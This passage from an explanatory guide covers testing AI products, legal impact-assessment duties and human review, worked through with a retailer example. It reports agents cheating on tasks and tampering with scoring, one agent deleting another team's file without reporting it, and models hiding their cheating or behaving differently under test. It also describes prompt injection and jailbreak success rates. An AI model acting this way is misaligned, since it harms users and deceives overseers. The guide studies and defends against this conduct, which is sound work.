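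The settings also make a large difference. Kelly and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 68% on the stricter measure at its highest reasoning effort and 35% at low effort. This setting controls how much the model works through before answering. A retailer that tests at high effort but launches at low effort to save money has not tested the configuration its customers will use.

### Groups, privacy and misuse

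An overall error rate can hide large differences between groups of people. If 90% of customers get wrong answers 1% of the time and the other 10% get them 12% of the time, the overall rate is only 2.1%. The testers therefore have to decide in advance how many cases to test from each group. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 2% and 4%, they need about 1,100 cases from each group, which is more than a random sample of 1,000 emails can provide.

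For the applicant ranking tool, the testers can also take a CV, change only the name or the dates that reveal the applicant's age, and see whether the rank changes. This works with fairly few CVs, but it can't detect the effect of anything the testers don't think to change, such as a career break or a postcode.

To test for privacy leaks, the retailer can create fake customers with distinctive addresses, log in as one of them and try to obtain another's address. Software can then search thousands of replies for the planted addresses. A model can also reveal sensitive details of its training data. OMB advises agencies to assess this risk and warns them not to assume that a model poses the same privacy risks as the underlying data.

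Resistance to misuse is harder to measure because attackers adapt and try again. Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs public competitions in which people try to make models break their rules. According to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the company launched in December 2026, participants made 5.7 million attempts and 2.8% succeeded. Only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants had any success, so a retailer that asks two employees to attack its assistant for an afternoon could easily miss weaknesses that exist.

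Even when each attempt is unlikely to work, an attacker can succeed by trying many times. In the November competition, attackers broke the most resistant model on 0.3% of attempts. If attempts were independent, someone who tried 200 times at that rate would have about a 45% chance of succeeding at least once.

Attackers can hide instructions in the material an assistant reads, which security researchers call indirect prompt injection. For example, a customer could attach a document containing an instruction to approve the refund. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that attackers had a 94.3% success rate against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL over 15 attempts, while Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest. The retailer should plant such instructions in its own test documents and run them against the complete product, including its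 filters.

### Agents that take actions

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, using tools that can, for example, pay a refund or edit an order. Checking its final message isn't enough, because an agent could report the correct refund after changing the purchase date in the customer's record so that the refund would be allowed.

Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026), in *VITAL*, propose a way of validating agents in drug development that checks an agent's steps as well as its result. In one of their examples, an agent choosing hospitals for a clinical trial reads the trial's requirements correctly and finds the right enrolment history, but one component doesn't pass on the hospitals' current capacity, so the ranking is misleading. They want organisations to write down in advance which actions the agent must not take and when it must hand over to a person.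 They also rate an agent's risk by what it could plausibly reach if a control failed. If the refund agent's password also opens the payroll system, the retailer should count payroll as within the agent's reach, or give the agent a password with narrower access. The proposal draws on a literature review, interviews with 18 experts and four example applications, so it is better evidence of what practitioners consider sensible than of how many failures the method catches.

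User reports can help testers decide what to look for. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public complaints about agents. An AI classifier labelled 43% of them as overeagerness and 17% as destructive actions, and rated 3.4% as severe. Nobody has verified the complaints, and people rarely post about an agent that worked, so the collection can't be used to estimate how often agents fail. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent exceeded its task and tried to conceal something.

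The retailer can run the refund agent in a copy of its order system with pretend money. After each run, software compares the records with their earlier state and lists every change. This exposes changes nobody asked for, even when the customer got the right refund.

Gray Swan measures a related problem, how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. According to Faisal, the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches the goal in a way that undermines that goal, or crosses a boundary it shouldn't. In one run, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

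Across the 20 models, the rate ranged from 0.8% to 62.8% of runs. The table shows some of these rates alongside the results of Kelly and colleagues.

| Model | Single-try accuracy | All 16 answers correct | Runs with cheating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 8.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 4.1% |
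| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 87.1% | 56.8% | 62.8% |

Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash are fairly close on consistency, with overlapping confidence intervals, but the Gemini model cheated about 15 times as often, so a buyer can't infer one property from the other. The cheating rates are imprecise because 25 scenarios is a small sample, and the interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. This makes the order of the leading models uncertain, but it can't explain the gap between 4% and 63%. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

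Telling an agent not to cheat reduces cheating but doesn't eliminate it. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The strictest set listed the prohibited behaviours and warned of automatic failure. Cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and an anti-cheating prompt made four models cheat more often. The retailer should therefore limit refunds in the payment software as well as in the agent's instructions.

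### Using AI to grade the answers

The consistency test for the refund assistant alone produces 4,000 answers, so the testers will probably want another language model to grade most of them. The grader receives the question, the assistant's answer and the correct answer, and returns a pass or a fail. The grader also makes mistakes, which the testers need to measure.

To check a grader, people label a few hundred answers without seeing its verdicts. The sample must include plenty of wrong answers. If 98% of the answers are right, a grader that passes everything will agree with people 98% of the time without catching a single wrong answer.

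Suppose people label 400 answers and find 40 wrong. The grader catches 32 of those 40, or 80%, and wrongly fails 18 of the 360 good ones, or 5%. It then fails 6% of 2,000 new answers. The testers can estimate the true error rate with a simple correction:

true rate = (share failed − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate)

This gives (6% − 5%) / (80% − 5%), or about 1.3%. Most of the 120 answers that the grader failed were fine. The estimate is fragile, because a false alarm rate of 6% would make it zero. It is safer to have people read every answer the grader fails, plus a random sample of those it passes. Missed failures also loosen the bound given by the rule of three. If the grader catches only 80% of failures, 300 clean trials count as only 240, and the bound rises to 1.25%.

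Kelly and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro to grade answers and had Claude Fable 5.2, a model from a different company, review the answers that Gemini failed. Claude flagged only 3% of those as possibly correct. The review couldn't find wrong answers that Gemini had passed, because it covered only the failures. They also had two models label the causes of the failures, and the models agreed in 84% of cases. Agreement between two models is weaker evidence than agreement with people, because both models can make the same mistake.

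UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, used an AI monitor to search agents' logs for cheating. It estimated how many cases the monitor misses by checking it against examples that people had identified, and it treats its results as lower bounds. People also miss things in long logs. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds shortcuts into the tasks and uses software to detect when an agent takes one, so it doesn't rely on an AI monitor or human reviewers. The retailer could do the same by leaving a fake manager's override code in its test records and logging every attempt to use it.

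### Testing a system you can't inspect

Most buyers can't see a vendor's model, code or training data, but nearly all of these tests are still possible. The buyer has to either query the service or give the vendor the test data, which are the two alternatives OMB gives agencies.

Querying the service is usually better because the buyer controls the settings, sees every answer and can repeat a question without warning. The buyer should test the version and configuration it plans to buy, with its own documents and tools. The vendor's terms have to permit this testing, so the buyer should ask before signing.

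Giving the vendor the test data makes sense if the buyer can't run the system itself, for instance because installation would take months. But the vendor then knows the questions and could tune the product to them. The buyer can reduce this problem by sending the questions without the correct answers, demanding all the raw outputs and grading them itself. It can also keep a second set of questions for after installation. If the system gets 98% on the first set and 91% on a similar second set, the buyer should ask why. If the test uses real customer emails, the vendor would receive personal data, so the buyer should remove identifying details and the contract should forbid the vendor from training on the emails.

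OMB encourages agencies to test the AI they buy in real-world conditions and to check that vendors aren't relying directly on the test data to train their systems. Public benchmarks carry the same risk that vendors will train on the test items. Gray Swan keeps its items private, and Kelly and colleagues published only about a fifth of theirs. Such benchmarks can help a buyer choose two or three products to test on its own cases.

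### Do the results predict real use?

Critics of pre-release testing object that products behave differently once people depend on them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concludes that reliable safety testing before deployment has become harder because models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations.

Models can pass tests by exploiting loopholes. In Kouremetis's study, models passed 41.5% of the cybersecurity tasks on average, but solved only 26.1% without cheating. A buyer who saw only the pass rate would have overestimated their ability by more than half. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model UK AISI tested tried to cheat at least sometimes on its cybersecurity evaluations, including GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6% of runs. It also reports that models often didn't disclose it afterwards,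 so asking an agent whether it followed the rules is a poor check.

Tests of a single agent can also miss what happens when several work together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A company that tests its agents one at a time and then gives them a shared workspace could therefore underestimate how often they will cheat.

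These studies show that tests can mislead, but they don't establish how much tests mislead for an ordinary product. They involve agents on tasks with a shortcut to exploit, and an assistant that answers questions about sofa deliveries has far fewer shortcuts available. None compared a customer service product's test results with its error rate after launch. For such products, the more common problem is probably that customers' messages differ from those in the test set. For example, people who used to write one careful email may send a chatbot six short messages.

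Defenders of testing can reply that the tests don't have to catch everything, because a staged release can find much of what they miss. The retailer could first have the assistant draft replies to real questions while clerks answer as usual, so that no customer sees its errors. The retailer could then let the assistant handle 1,000 conversations, have clerks read them all, and expand only if the results meet the same pass marks. If the true failure rate is 1%, about 10 customers would be affected instead of 1,000. Under OMB's rules for pilots, people should also be able to opt in and out when possible, with enough notice to make an informed decision.

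Monitoring can also miss failures. If the assistant fails in 10 of 100,000 conversations and clerks read 500 at random, they have about a 5% chance of seeing any of the failures. Complaints will reveal some of the others, but a customer who believes a wrong refund deadline has no reason to complain. The retailer should combine random checks with targeted ones, such as a search for every reply that mentions a deadline.

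A staged release works best when the organisation can notice and correct mistakes. A retailer can pay a wrongly refused refund a week late, but a rejected job applicant has probably gone elsewhere by then, and the retailer never learns how well they would have done the job. A tool that ranks job applications therefore needs stronger evidence before launch than one that handles refunds. After launch, recruiters should keep reading a random sample of low-ranked applications to find suitable candidates the tool ranked too low.

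## The written impact assessment and the laws that require one

By this point the recruiters' applicant ranking tool has a risk level and test results. The impact assessment combines these in one document with the tool's purpose, likely harms and planned safeguards. The person who approves or refuses the tool may never have seen it working, so most of what they know about it will come from this document.

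### The seven items in the federal assessment

OMB lists seven items that a US federal agency must cover in its impact assessment of a high-impact use. The retailer isn't a federal agency, but it could use the same list for its ranking tool.

| Item | A useful answer | An empty answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose and expected benefit | Interview people within 10 days instead of 21, and miss no more suitable applicants than recruiters do now | "Improve efficiency in hiring" |
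| Data and model capability | Tested on 1,500 past applications, few of them from people over 60; the vendor won't describe its training data | "The model was trained on high-quality data" |
| Potential impacts | The tool ranks 6% of suitable applicants too low for a recruiter to see them, about 24 people a year; recruiters will also read a random tenth of the low-ranked applications | "Bias is possible, but a recruiter makes the final decision" |
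| Reassessment | Repeat the tests every six months and before switching to a new model version | "We will review the tool regularly" |
| Costs | $40,000 a year, including testing and the extra reading; saves 200 recruiter hours | "Significant savings" |
| Independent review | A reviewer from another department points out that nobody tested applications from people writing in a second language | "Reviewed, no comments" |
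| Risk acceptance | A named manager signs below a list of the remaining risks | A signature with no list |

OMB wants the purpose supported by specific metrics or qualitative analysis, and a comparison with the existing process. A speed target alone would be a poor metric for the ranking tool, because ranking applicants at random would also get people to interview sooner. The team also has to measure whether the right people get interviews.

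The data item covers the data used to design, train, test and operate the system, how it was collected and prepared, and whether it suits the purpose. Where relevant, the agency must also describe what the data contains about groups protected by federal discrimination law. A buyer often can't answer all of this. Recording that the vendor won't say is more useful than repeating the vendor's general assurance, because it gives the approver a reason to ask for more tests.

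OMB also wants assessments to use target variables that anticipate real-world outcomes. If the testers count applicants as suitable because recruiters chose them, a tool that copies the recruiters' prejudices will score well. Performance in the job would be a better measure, but the retailer has that data only for people it hired. The team should record in the assessment which measure it used and who is missing from the data.

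The section on impacts must cover privacy, civil rights, civil liberties and planned safeguards. It must also consider the effects of not using AI. For example, recruiters who have to get through 4,000 applications a year probably skim many of them, so the current process also loses good applicants.

Putting numbers on a harm can show that a safeguard is weak, which the empty answer in the table would not do. Suppose 400 of the 4,000 applicants are suitable and the tool hides 6% of them, or 24 people. If recruiters read a random tenth of the low-ranked applications, they will find about two of the 24. This check is worth doing because it reveals how often the tool fails, but it leaves most of the harm in place.

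The cost item is a good place to look for contradictions. If a recruiter spends five minutes on each application, reading all 4,000 takes about 333 hours. A team that promises to save 300 of those hours can't also promise that a recruiter will read every application.

OMB requires the agency to include the independent reviewer's comments in the assessment and show them to the person who accepts the risk. It doesn't give the reviewer a veto or require the team to answer the comments. The retailer could add a column for the team's reply, so the approver can see which objections are still open.

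Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to document that their high-impact uses follow OMB's minimum practices, including the assessment. They must stop using AI that doesn't comply. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a particular system if meeting it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year. Intelligence agencies don't have to follow the practices, and the memorandum doesn't cover national security systems. It also creates no rights for the public, so a rejected applicant can't use it to demand the assessment.

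### California's risk assessment

California's duty comes from its privacy law and therefore depends on what a business does with personal information. Francis and Gluck (2025), in *CCPA Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, and Cybersecurity Audits*, a brief for the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, list six triggers:

- selling or sharing personal information
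- processing sensitive personal information, with some exceptions for employers
- using automated technology to make a significant decision about someone
- inferring traits such as ability or reliability from systematic observation of job applicants, students or workers
- inferring such traits from someone's presence in a sensitive location
- using personal information to train technology that makes significant decisions, verifies identity, or recognises faces or emotions

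Some of these triggers apply even when a person makes every decision. The third trigger doesn't apply to the ranking tool if a recruiter reads all 200 applications and can overrule the ranking. But if the retailer films its warehouse staff continuously and uses software to predict their performance, it needs an assessment even if a person decides on promotions.

The business must state specifically why it processes personal information, and phrases such as "to improve our services" are not specific enough. It must also identify the minimum personal information it needs, roughly how many people the processing affects, where the information comes from and who receives it. For automated decisions, it must describe the system's logic, including any assumptions and limitations. It then lists its safeguards and records whether it will go ahead with the processing. Employees whose duties include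 the processing must take part in the assessment, and the business may also consult outside experts or the people affected.

The business must also weigh the benefits against the risks to privacy. The rules' stated goal is to restrict or prohibit processing when the risks outweigh the benefits. OMB sets no such test and leaves the balance to the person who signs. Francis and Gluck point out that a California business must identify the benefits and negative impacts but doesn't have to include them in the report that regulators can request. A regulator could therefore receive a list of safeguards without the harms they are supposed to address. It can subpoena other records, but those will show the harms only if the business wrote them down. The retailer should still include the harms in the report because its own approver needs them.

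A business must complete the assessment before it starts the processing. It has until December 31, 2027 to assess processing that began before the rules took effect on January 1, 2026. It must review each assessment at least every three years and update it within 45 days of a material change. A tool that ranks 4,000 applicants a year could process almost 500 people in those 45 days, so it is safer to reassess before making the change.

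Regulators won't automatically receive the assessments. By April 1, 2028, an executive must tell the state privacy agency how many assessments the business carried out in 2026 and 2027, which triggers applied and which categories of personal information were involved, and attest that the information is true. Filings are then due every year. Earlier drafts would have required businesses to submit shortened versions of the assessments themselves. The final rules let the agency or the attorney general demand a full report, which the business must hand over within 30 days. Because the filings don't show whether the assessments were good, their quality will depend on how often regulators ask to see one.

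### The EU's fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires some deployers of high-risk systems to assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use. The duty covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and any deployer that uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to set prices and assess risk for life or health insurance. It doesn't cover AI used as a safety component in critical infrastructure.

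The deployer must describe how it will use the system, for how long and how often, which groups of people it is likely to affect, what specific risks they face, how humans will oversee it, and what it will do if the risks materialise, including how people can complain. It must then notify the national market surveillance authority of the results. It can reuse an earlier assessment for a similar case and build on the data protection assessment that EU privacy law often requires.

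Most private employers don't have to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. The retailer's ranking tool is high-risk under the Act, but a furniture shop doesn't provide a public service, so it wouldn't need an assessment. It would need one if it used AI to decide which customers are creditworthy enough to pay in instalments. Because the retailer built the ranking tool itself, it is also the tool's provider and would still have to run a risk management process and keep technical documentation.

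Article 27 requires the deployer to identify risks, and lets it rely on the provider's information to do so. It doesn't require the deployer to report its own error rates. A hospital could therefore complete all six parts of the assessment without running the system on any of its own cases. OMB avoids this by separately requiring testing before deployment.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit, and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products. After a political agreement in May 2026, the EU postponed the first date to December 2, 2027 and the second to August 2, 2028.

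| | US federal agencies | California | EU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who must assess | Agencies with high-impact uses | Businesses above the privacy law's size thresholds, if one of six triggers applies | Public bodies, providers of public services, and users of AI for credit or for life and health insurance |
| Main concern | Effects on the public, compared with the current process | Whether privacy risks outweigh benefits | Harm to the fundamental rights of particular groups |
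| Updates | Periodically and after significant modifications | Every three years and within 45 days of a material change | When the deployer finds that something has changed |
| Who receives it | The official who accepts the risk | Regulators, on request | The authority receives the results |

Organisations that no law covers can use ISO/IEC 42005, a voluntary international standard published in 2025. It explains when to carry out an impact assessment, whom to involve and how to document the results. It covers intended uses and foreseeable misuse, and effects on individuals, groups and society. It contains guidance rather than requirements, so using it doesn't prove compliance with any of these laws.

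### Colorado repeals its assessment duty

Colorado's 2024 law, the first broad state AI law in the US, would have required impact assessments. It was due to start in June 2026 but never took effect.

According to Proskauer's *Major Developments Put Colorado's AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation*, a law firm's commentary, a state working group proposed a narrower replacement for the law on March 17, 2026. Legislators introduced the bill on May 1, the Senate passed it on May 7, and the governor signed it on May 14. Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI act*, another law firm's summary, lists the duty of reasonable care, risk management programmes and impact assessments among the requirements the new law removed. From January 1, 2027, deployers will instead have to notify people, explain bad outcomes and offer human review.

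Some of the information needed for an assessment will still be available. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, also from a law firm, explains that developers must tell deployers about a system's intended uses, training data categories and known limitations. Deployers must keep records for three years, and the Colorado Privacy Act may separately require an assessment.

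Goodwin also expects the new liability rules to encourage assessments. If a rejected applicant wins a discrimination claim under existing law, the vendor and the employer share liability according to their fault, and neither can use a contract to pass its share to the other. Each therefore has a reason to keep evidence that it tested the tool. But some employers may choose not to assess the tool, because an assessment that records a serious disparity would help the applicant if the employer launched the tool anyway.

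### The unfinished rules and xAI's lawsuit

The details of Colorado's new duties are still open. The attorney general must adopt rules before January 1, 2027, according to the office's rulemaking page, *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. The October version was an interim draft, and the attorney general doesn't appear to have adopted final rules by early December. Davis Polk treats the start date as conditional on the rules being ready, while the attorney general's page gives January 1 without that condition.

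Business groups and consumer groups made opposing requests at the October 26 hearing. Crenshaw asked for at least 12 months between the final rules and the first obligations. The attorney general has offered to focus first on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw objects that such a statement doesn't bind future enforcement. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, and two other consumer organisations asked for stronger rules.

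xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, added to the uncertainty in April 2026 by suing to challenge Colorado's 2024 law. The US Justice Department intervened on xAI's side. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* describes this as the Trump administration's first move in court to limit states' power to regulate AI. xAI, the Justice Department and Colorado's attorney general then jointly asked the court to pause the case.

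Magistrate Judge Chung granted the request on April 27 (*Minute Order*, 2026). The order also covers any replacement law from the same legislative session. Within 28 days after Colorado adopts its final rules, xAI must ask for a preliminary injunction, which would block the law while the case continues. The attorney general can't investigate or penalise violations that happen up to 14 days after the court rules on the injunction request.

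If Colorado adopted its rules on December 20, xAI would have until January 17 to file its motion. If the court then ruled on March 17, the attorney general could act only on violations after March 31, even though the law would have been in effect since January 1. Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement was still suspended in October. Because individuals can't sue under the new law, the pause removes most of the legal pressure for now, though people can still bring claims under ordinary discrimination law.

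An employer that hires in Colorado should still prepare for January 1. The pause protects it from one enforcer for an unknown period, and building a process to explain and review decisions would take longer than 14 days.

### Should the law require assessments?

Opponents of mandatory assessments object mainly to paperwork that may never help anyone. Proskauer calls many of the 2024 law's requirements "onerous". Opponents think the law should attach duties to decisions instead, because a rejected applicant can use an explanation or a human review but gets nothing directly from a document in the employer's files.

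The cost argument is strongest for small organisations. Suppose an assessment takes 20 working days at $500 a day, or $10,000 in total. The retailer would pay $2.50 for each of its 4,000 applicants, while a company with ten applicants a year would pay $1,000 for each. Legislators can limit this burden by exempting small companies. Colorado's 2024 law exempted deployers with fewer than 50 full-time employees from the assessment duty if they met certain conditions, such as not training the system on their own data. California's size thresholds also exclude most small businesses.

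Prescriptive rules can also make assessments worse, because a team that has to fill in every field for every system has less time to examine the few risks that matter. Francis and Gluck note that California fixes the list of operational details a business must record, while Colorado's privacy rules let the business decide how much detail to include.

Supporters answer that an organisation can't choose sensible safeguards without knowing what goes wrong. If the ranking tool marks people down for career breaks, a notice that AI took part won't fix that. Neither will asking recruiters to check the top 20 applications, because the affected people are further down the list.

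They also point out that complaints come after the harm, and that many people who could complain don't. Suppose the retailer rejects 3,700 of its 4,000 applicants, 80 of them by mistake. If 5% of rejected applicants ask for a review, the retailer gets 185 requests, of which about four concern real mistakes. Even perfect reviewers would correct only those four, and the retailer would struggle to see a pattern in four cases over a year. Wrongly rejected people may complain more often than others, but many can't tell that the rejection was wrong because they never see the other applications.

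Assessments have the opposite weakness. They can reveal that a tool treats a whole group badly, but they can't correct the record of someone whose CV the software misread. The two kinds of duty therefore catch different errors, and the case for requiring an assessment depends on how visible the errors are. If a retailer refuses a customer an instalment plan because of a false debt on file, the customer may recognise the mistake as soon as they get an explanation, whereas a rejected job applicant usually can't. For tools that rank thousands of people, the supporters have the better argument, since a right to complain does little for people who don't know anything went wrong.

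Colorado's new duties may also be hard to meet without something like an assessment. An employer that must explain what part a tool played in a rejection has to know how the tool works and how recruiters use it. Goodwin expects businesses to turn to AI governance frameworks for this reason. The repeal may therefore mainly change which employers carry out assessments. Careful employers will probably continue, and employers whose tools nobody has checked are the most likely to stop.

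### Evidence on quality and cost

There is little public evidence about the quality of these assessments, partly because most of the duties are new. Colorado's 2024 law never produced any assessments. The EU's duty starts in December 2027, and California's first filings, due in 2028, will contain counts rather than assessments. US federal agencies should have finished assessments by now, but OMB's memorandum requires them to publish only summaries of waivers and of decisions that a use isn't high-impact. Canadian departments publish their questionnaire results, but a score doesn't show whether the underlying tests were sound.

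Evidence on costs is also thin. Crenshaw complains that Colorado published no quantitative analysis of its proposed rules' cost to businesses. According to the attorney general's page, anyone could request a cost-benefit analysis within five days of the rules' publication, a short window for a small company to notice. Even a good estimate for the new rules wouldn't settle the argument about the old ones, because notices and reviews cost money each time a company uses them, while most of an assessment's cost comes before launch.

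An organisation can collect some of this evidence itself by recording how many hours each assessment takes and whether it changes anything, such as adding a safeguard, delaying a launch or stopping a proposal. If 20 assessments in a row change nothing, either none of the proposals needed changing or people are treating the assessment as a formality. By the same calculation as for clean test trials, the true share of assessments that change something could still be as high as 14%. That share might justify the time spent on assessing a hiring tool, but not a tool that summarises meetings.

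## Human review: design, legal standards and evidence

An organisation may promise in its impact assessment that a person will check the system's output. The approver can't judge that promise without knowing what the person will see, how long they will have for each case and what they can change.

### Four arrangements

An organisation can have people approve every output, review only some outputs, supervise the system with the power to stop it, or hear appeals after a decision. Suppose a large online shop's assistant sends 10,000 replies a day, and 200 of them contain a serious mistake. The table is based on the assumptions that reviewers correct 80% of the mistakes in the replies they read, and that each reviewer can read carefully for six hours a day.

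| Arrangement | What the reviewer sees | Time and staff | Mistakes that get through each day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approval of every output | The customer's message, the draft reply and the order | 2 minutes each; 56 people | 40 |
| Review of flagged outputs | The same, for 1,000 replies that software picked out | 2 minutes each; 6 people | 88, if the flags cover 140 of the mistakes |
| Review of a random sample | The same, for 500 replies | 2 minutes each; 3 people | 192 |
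| Supervision with power to stop | Totals, such as refunds paid per hour | One person on duty | 200, unless a sudden fault changes the totals |
| Appeal after a decision | The whole file and the customer's objection | 30 minutes each; 9 people | 192, if 5% of the affected customers appeal |

Full approval of 10,000 replies at two minutes each takes about 333 hours, which requires about 56 clerks working six hours each. A team should do this calculation before it promises that a person will check every reply. If the shop has only 10 clerks, they have about 22 seconds per reply and will probably approve most replies after a glance.

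Staffing for an average day isn't enough either. If 13,000 replies arrive on the Monday after a sale, 56 clerks will finish the day about 2,900 behind, and their manager will be tempted to ask them to read faster. Having clerks approve every reply is more realistic for small volumes. Two clerks could read the replies to the furniture retailer's 100,000 enquiries a year, or about 274 a day. The assistant's value would then depend on how much longer the clerks would take to write the replies themselves.

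Flags direct reviewers to likely problems, such as refunds above a certain amount or messages that mention an injury. If reviewers check only flagged replies, they miss the mistakes in the rest, 60 a day in this example. The shop therefore also needs to review a random sample of the unflagged replies, which prevents very little harm directly but shows how many mistakes the flags miss.

Hiding an AI's uncertain outputs instead of flagging them can lead reviewers to miss problems. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), a study with clinicians, found that withholding uncertain predictions reduced the harm from automation bias overall but increased missed cases (false negatives). Clinicians who see no warning may assume that nothing is wrong.

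A supervisor with a stop button is useful against sudden faults. Suppose a bad update makes a refund agent pay 30 refunds an hour that it should refuse. If the supervisor notices after two hours and needs ten minutes to shut the agent down, the shop will have made 65 wrong payments, some of which it may recover. But the supervisor won't notice the agent's usual 200 mistakes, because they are already part of the normal totals.

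Appeals give the reviewer the most information about each case, including facts that only the customer knows. But if 1% of the customers who got a correct reply also appeal, the shop receives 108 appeals a day, which take 54 hours to review. Appeals still don't help most of the customers who got a wrong reply, because they never find out that it was wrong.

Correcting single outputs also leaves the cause in place. If 30 clerks each correct the same wrong refund deadline, someone still needs to notice the pattern and replace the outdated policy document that caused the error. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight of individual outputs from systemic oversight, in which people look at results over days or weeks and then retrain or redesign the system. It adds a separate layer for enforcing rules and contracts.

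### What the law counts as human review

California's rules on automated decisions don't cover a tool if a person who meets three conditions is involved in the decision. According to National Law Review, a legal news site, that person must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A clerk with 22 seconds per case may know how to read the output and have full authority, but can hardly analyse the other relevant information. If a trainee recruiter reads every application carefully, but only a manager can depart from the tool's ranking and the manager looks only at that ranking, neither meets all three conditions.

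Even when a tool falls under California's rules, a business can avoid some duties, notably the duty to let people opt out of automated decisions, by letting them appeal to a human reviewer. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, that reviewer must also understand the output and be able to change the decision, and the oversight must be substantive and documented.

In Colorado, people can request human review after an AI-influenced decision has gone against them. The law defines "meaningful human review" in more detail than California does. According to Holland & Knight's (2026) summary of the signed law, the reviewer must have training for the review, authority to approve, modify or override the decision, and access to information about the system. The reviewer must also consider primary evidence and not default to the system's output. For a job applicant, primary evidence would presumably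 include the application itself, not just the score. In the bill as introduced, the Colorado General Assembly specified that the information about the system covers the output's intended use, its material limitations, the categories of input and the principal factors behind the output. The reviewer doesn't need the source code or other trade secrets.

Under this right, companies must offer review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", a condition quoted by the employment law firm Ogletree Deakins. A company with 3,700 rejected applicants could argue that it can't afford a careful review for everyone who asks. The attorney general's rules may leave less room for that argument, since the law directs the office to adopt rules on meaningful human review as well as on notices (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

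Article 14 of the EU AI Act is mainly a design requirement. The provider of a high-risk system must build it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, with measures that suit the risks and the system's autonomy. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a list of suspects, at least two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. Some police and border uses are exempt from this two-person check.

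None of the three laws sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. Colorado's ban on defaulting to the system's output comes closest to a performance standard, but compliance is hard to check from the records. If a reviewer upholds 50 rejections in a row, the record looks the same whether or not they examined each case.

### Experiments with reviewers

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output even when other evidence contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants to show how mental shortcuts contribute to it. In that experiment, reported in *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked online workers to check ten emissions figures against tables from company reports. They told the workers that every figure came from an AI, but had prepared the figures themselves to control the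 errors. Half the participants only had to mark wrong figures, while the others also had to correct them.

Requiring extra typing to correct a figure changed which mistakes participants made more than how many they made. Participants who had to type rejected fewer figures, so they let more wrong ones through but also rejected fewer correct ones. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, but this difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for other factors.

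Neither accuracy rate is impressive. The researchers scored each participant on seven figures, four of which were wrong, so rejecting all seven without looking would have given 57% accuracy. Participants caught 82% of misspelt numbers and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules. The last result is the most useful for designing a review, because fluent AI systems often make mistakes of that kind, such as misreading an exception in a returns policy.

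A bonus for the most accurate 10% of participants made no difference. Participants who were sceptical of AI did better than enthusiasts, mainly because they let fewer errors pass, although they also rejected more correct figures. The researchers measured these attitudes in a survey and couldn't assign them at random, so the result doesn't show that teaching people to distrust AI would make them more accurate.

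In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied harder questions, on which the reviewers knew less than the AI. In their first study, 192 people each answered four questions on medicine, two areas of law and Lojban, an invented language. They answered alone, then questioned a language model and answered again. They knew that the model was usually but not always right, and it was right on three of the four questions. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, below the 75% they would have scored by copying the model's answers.

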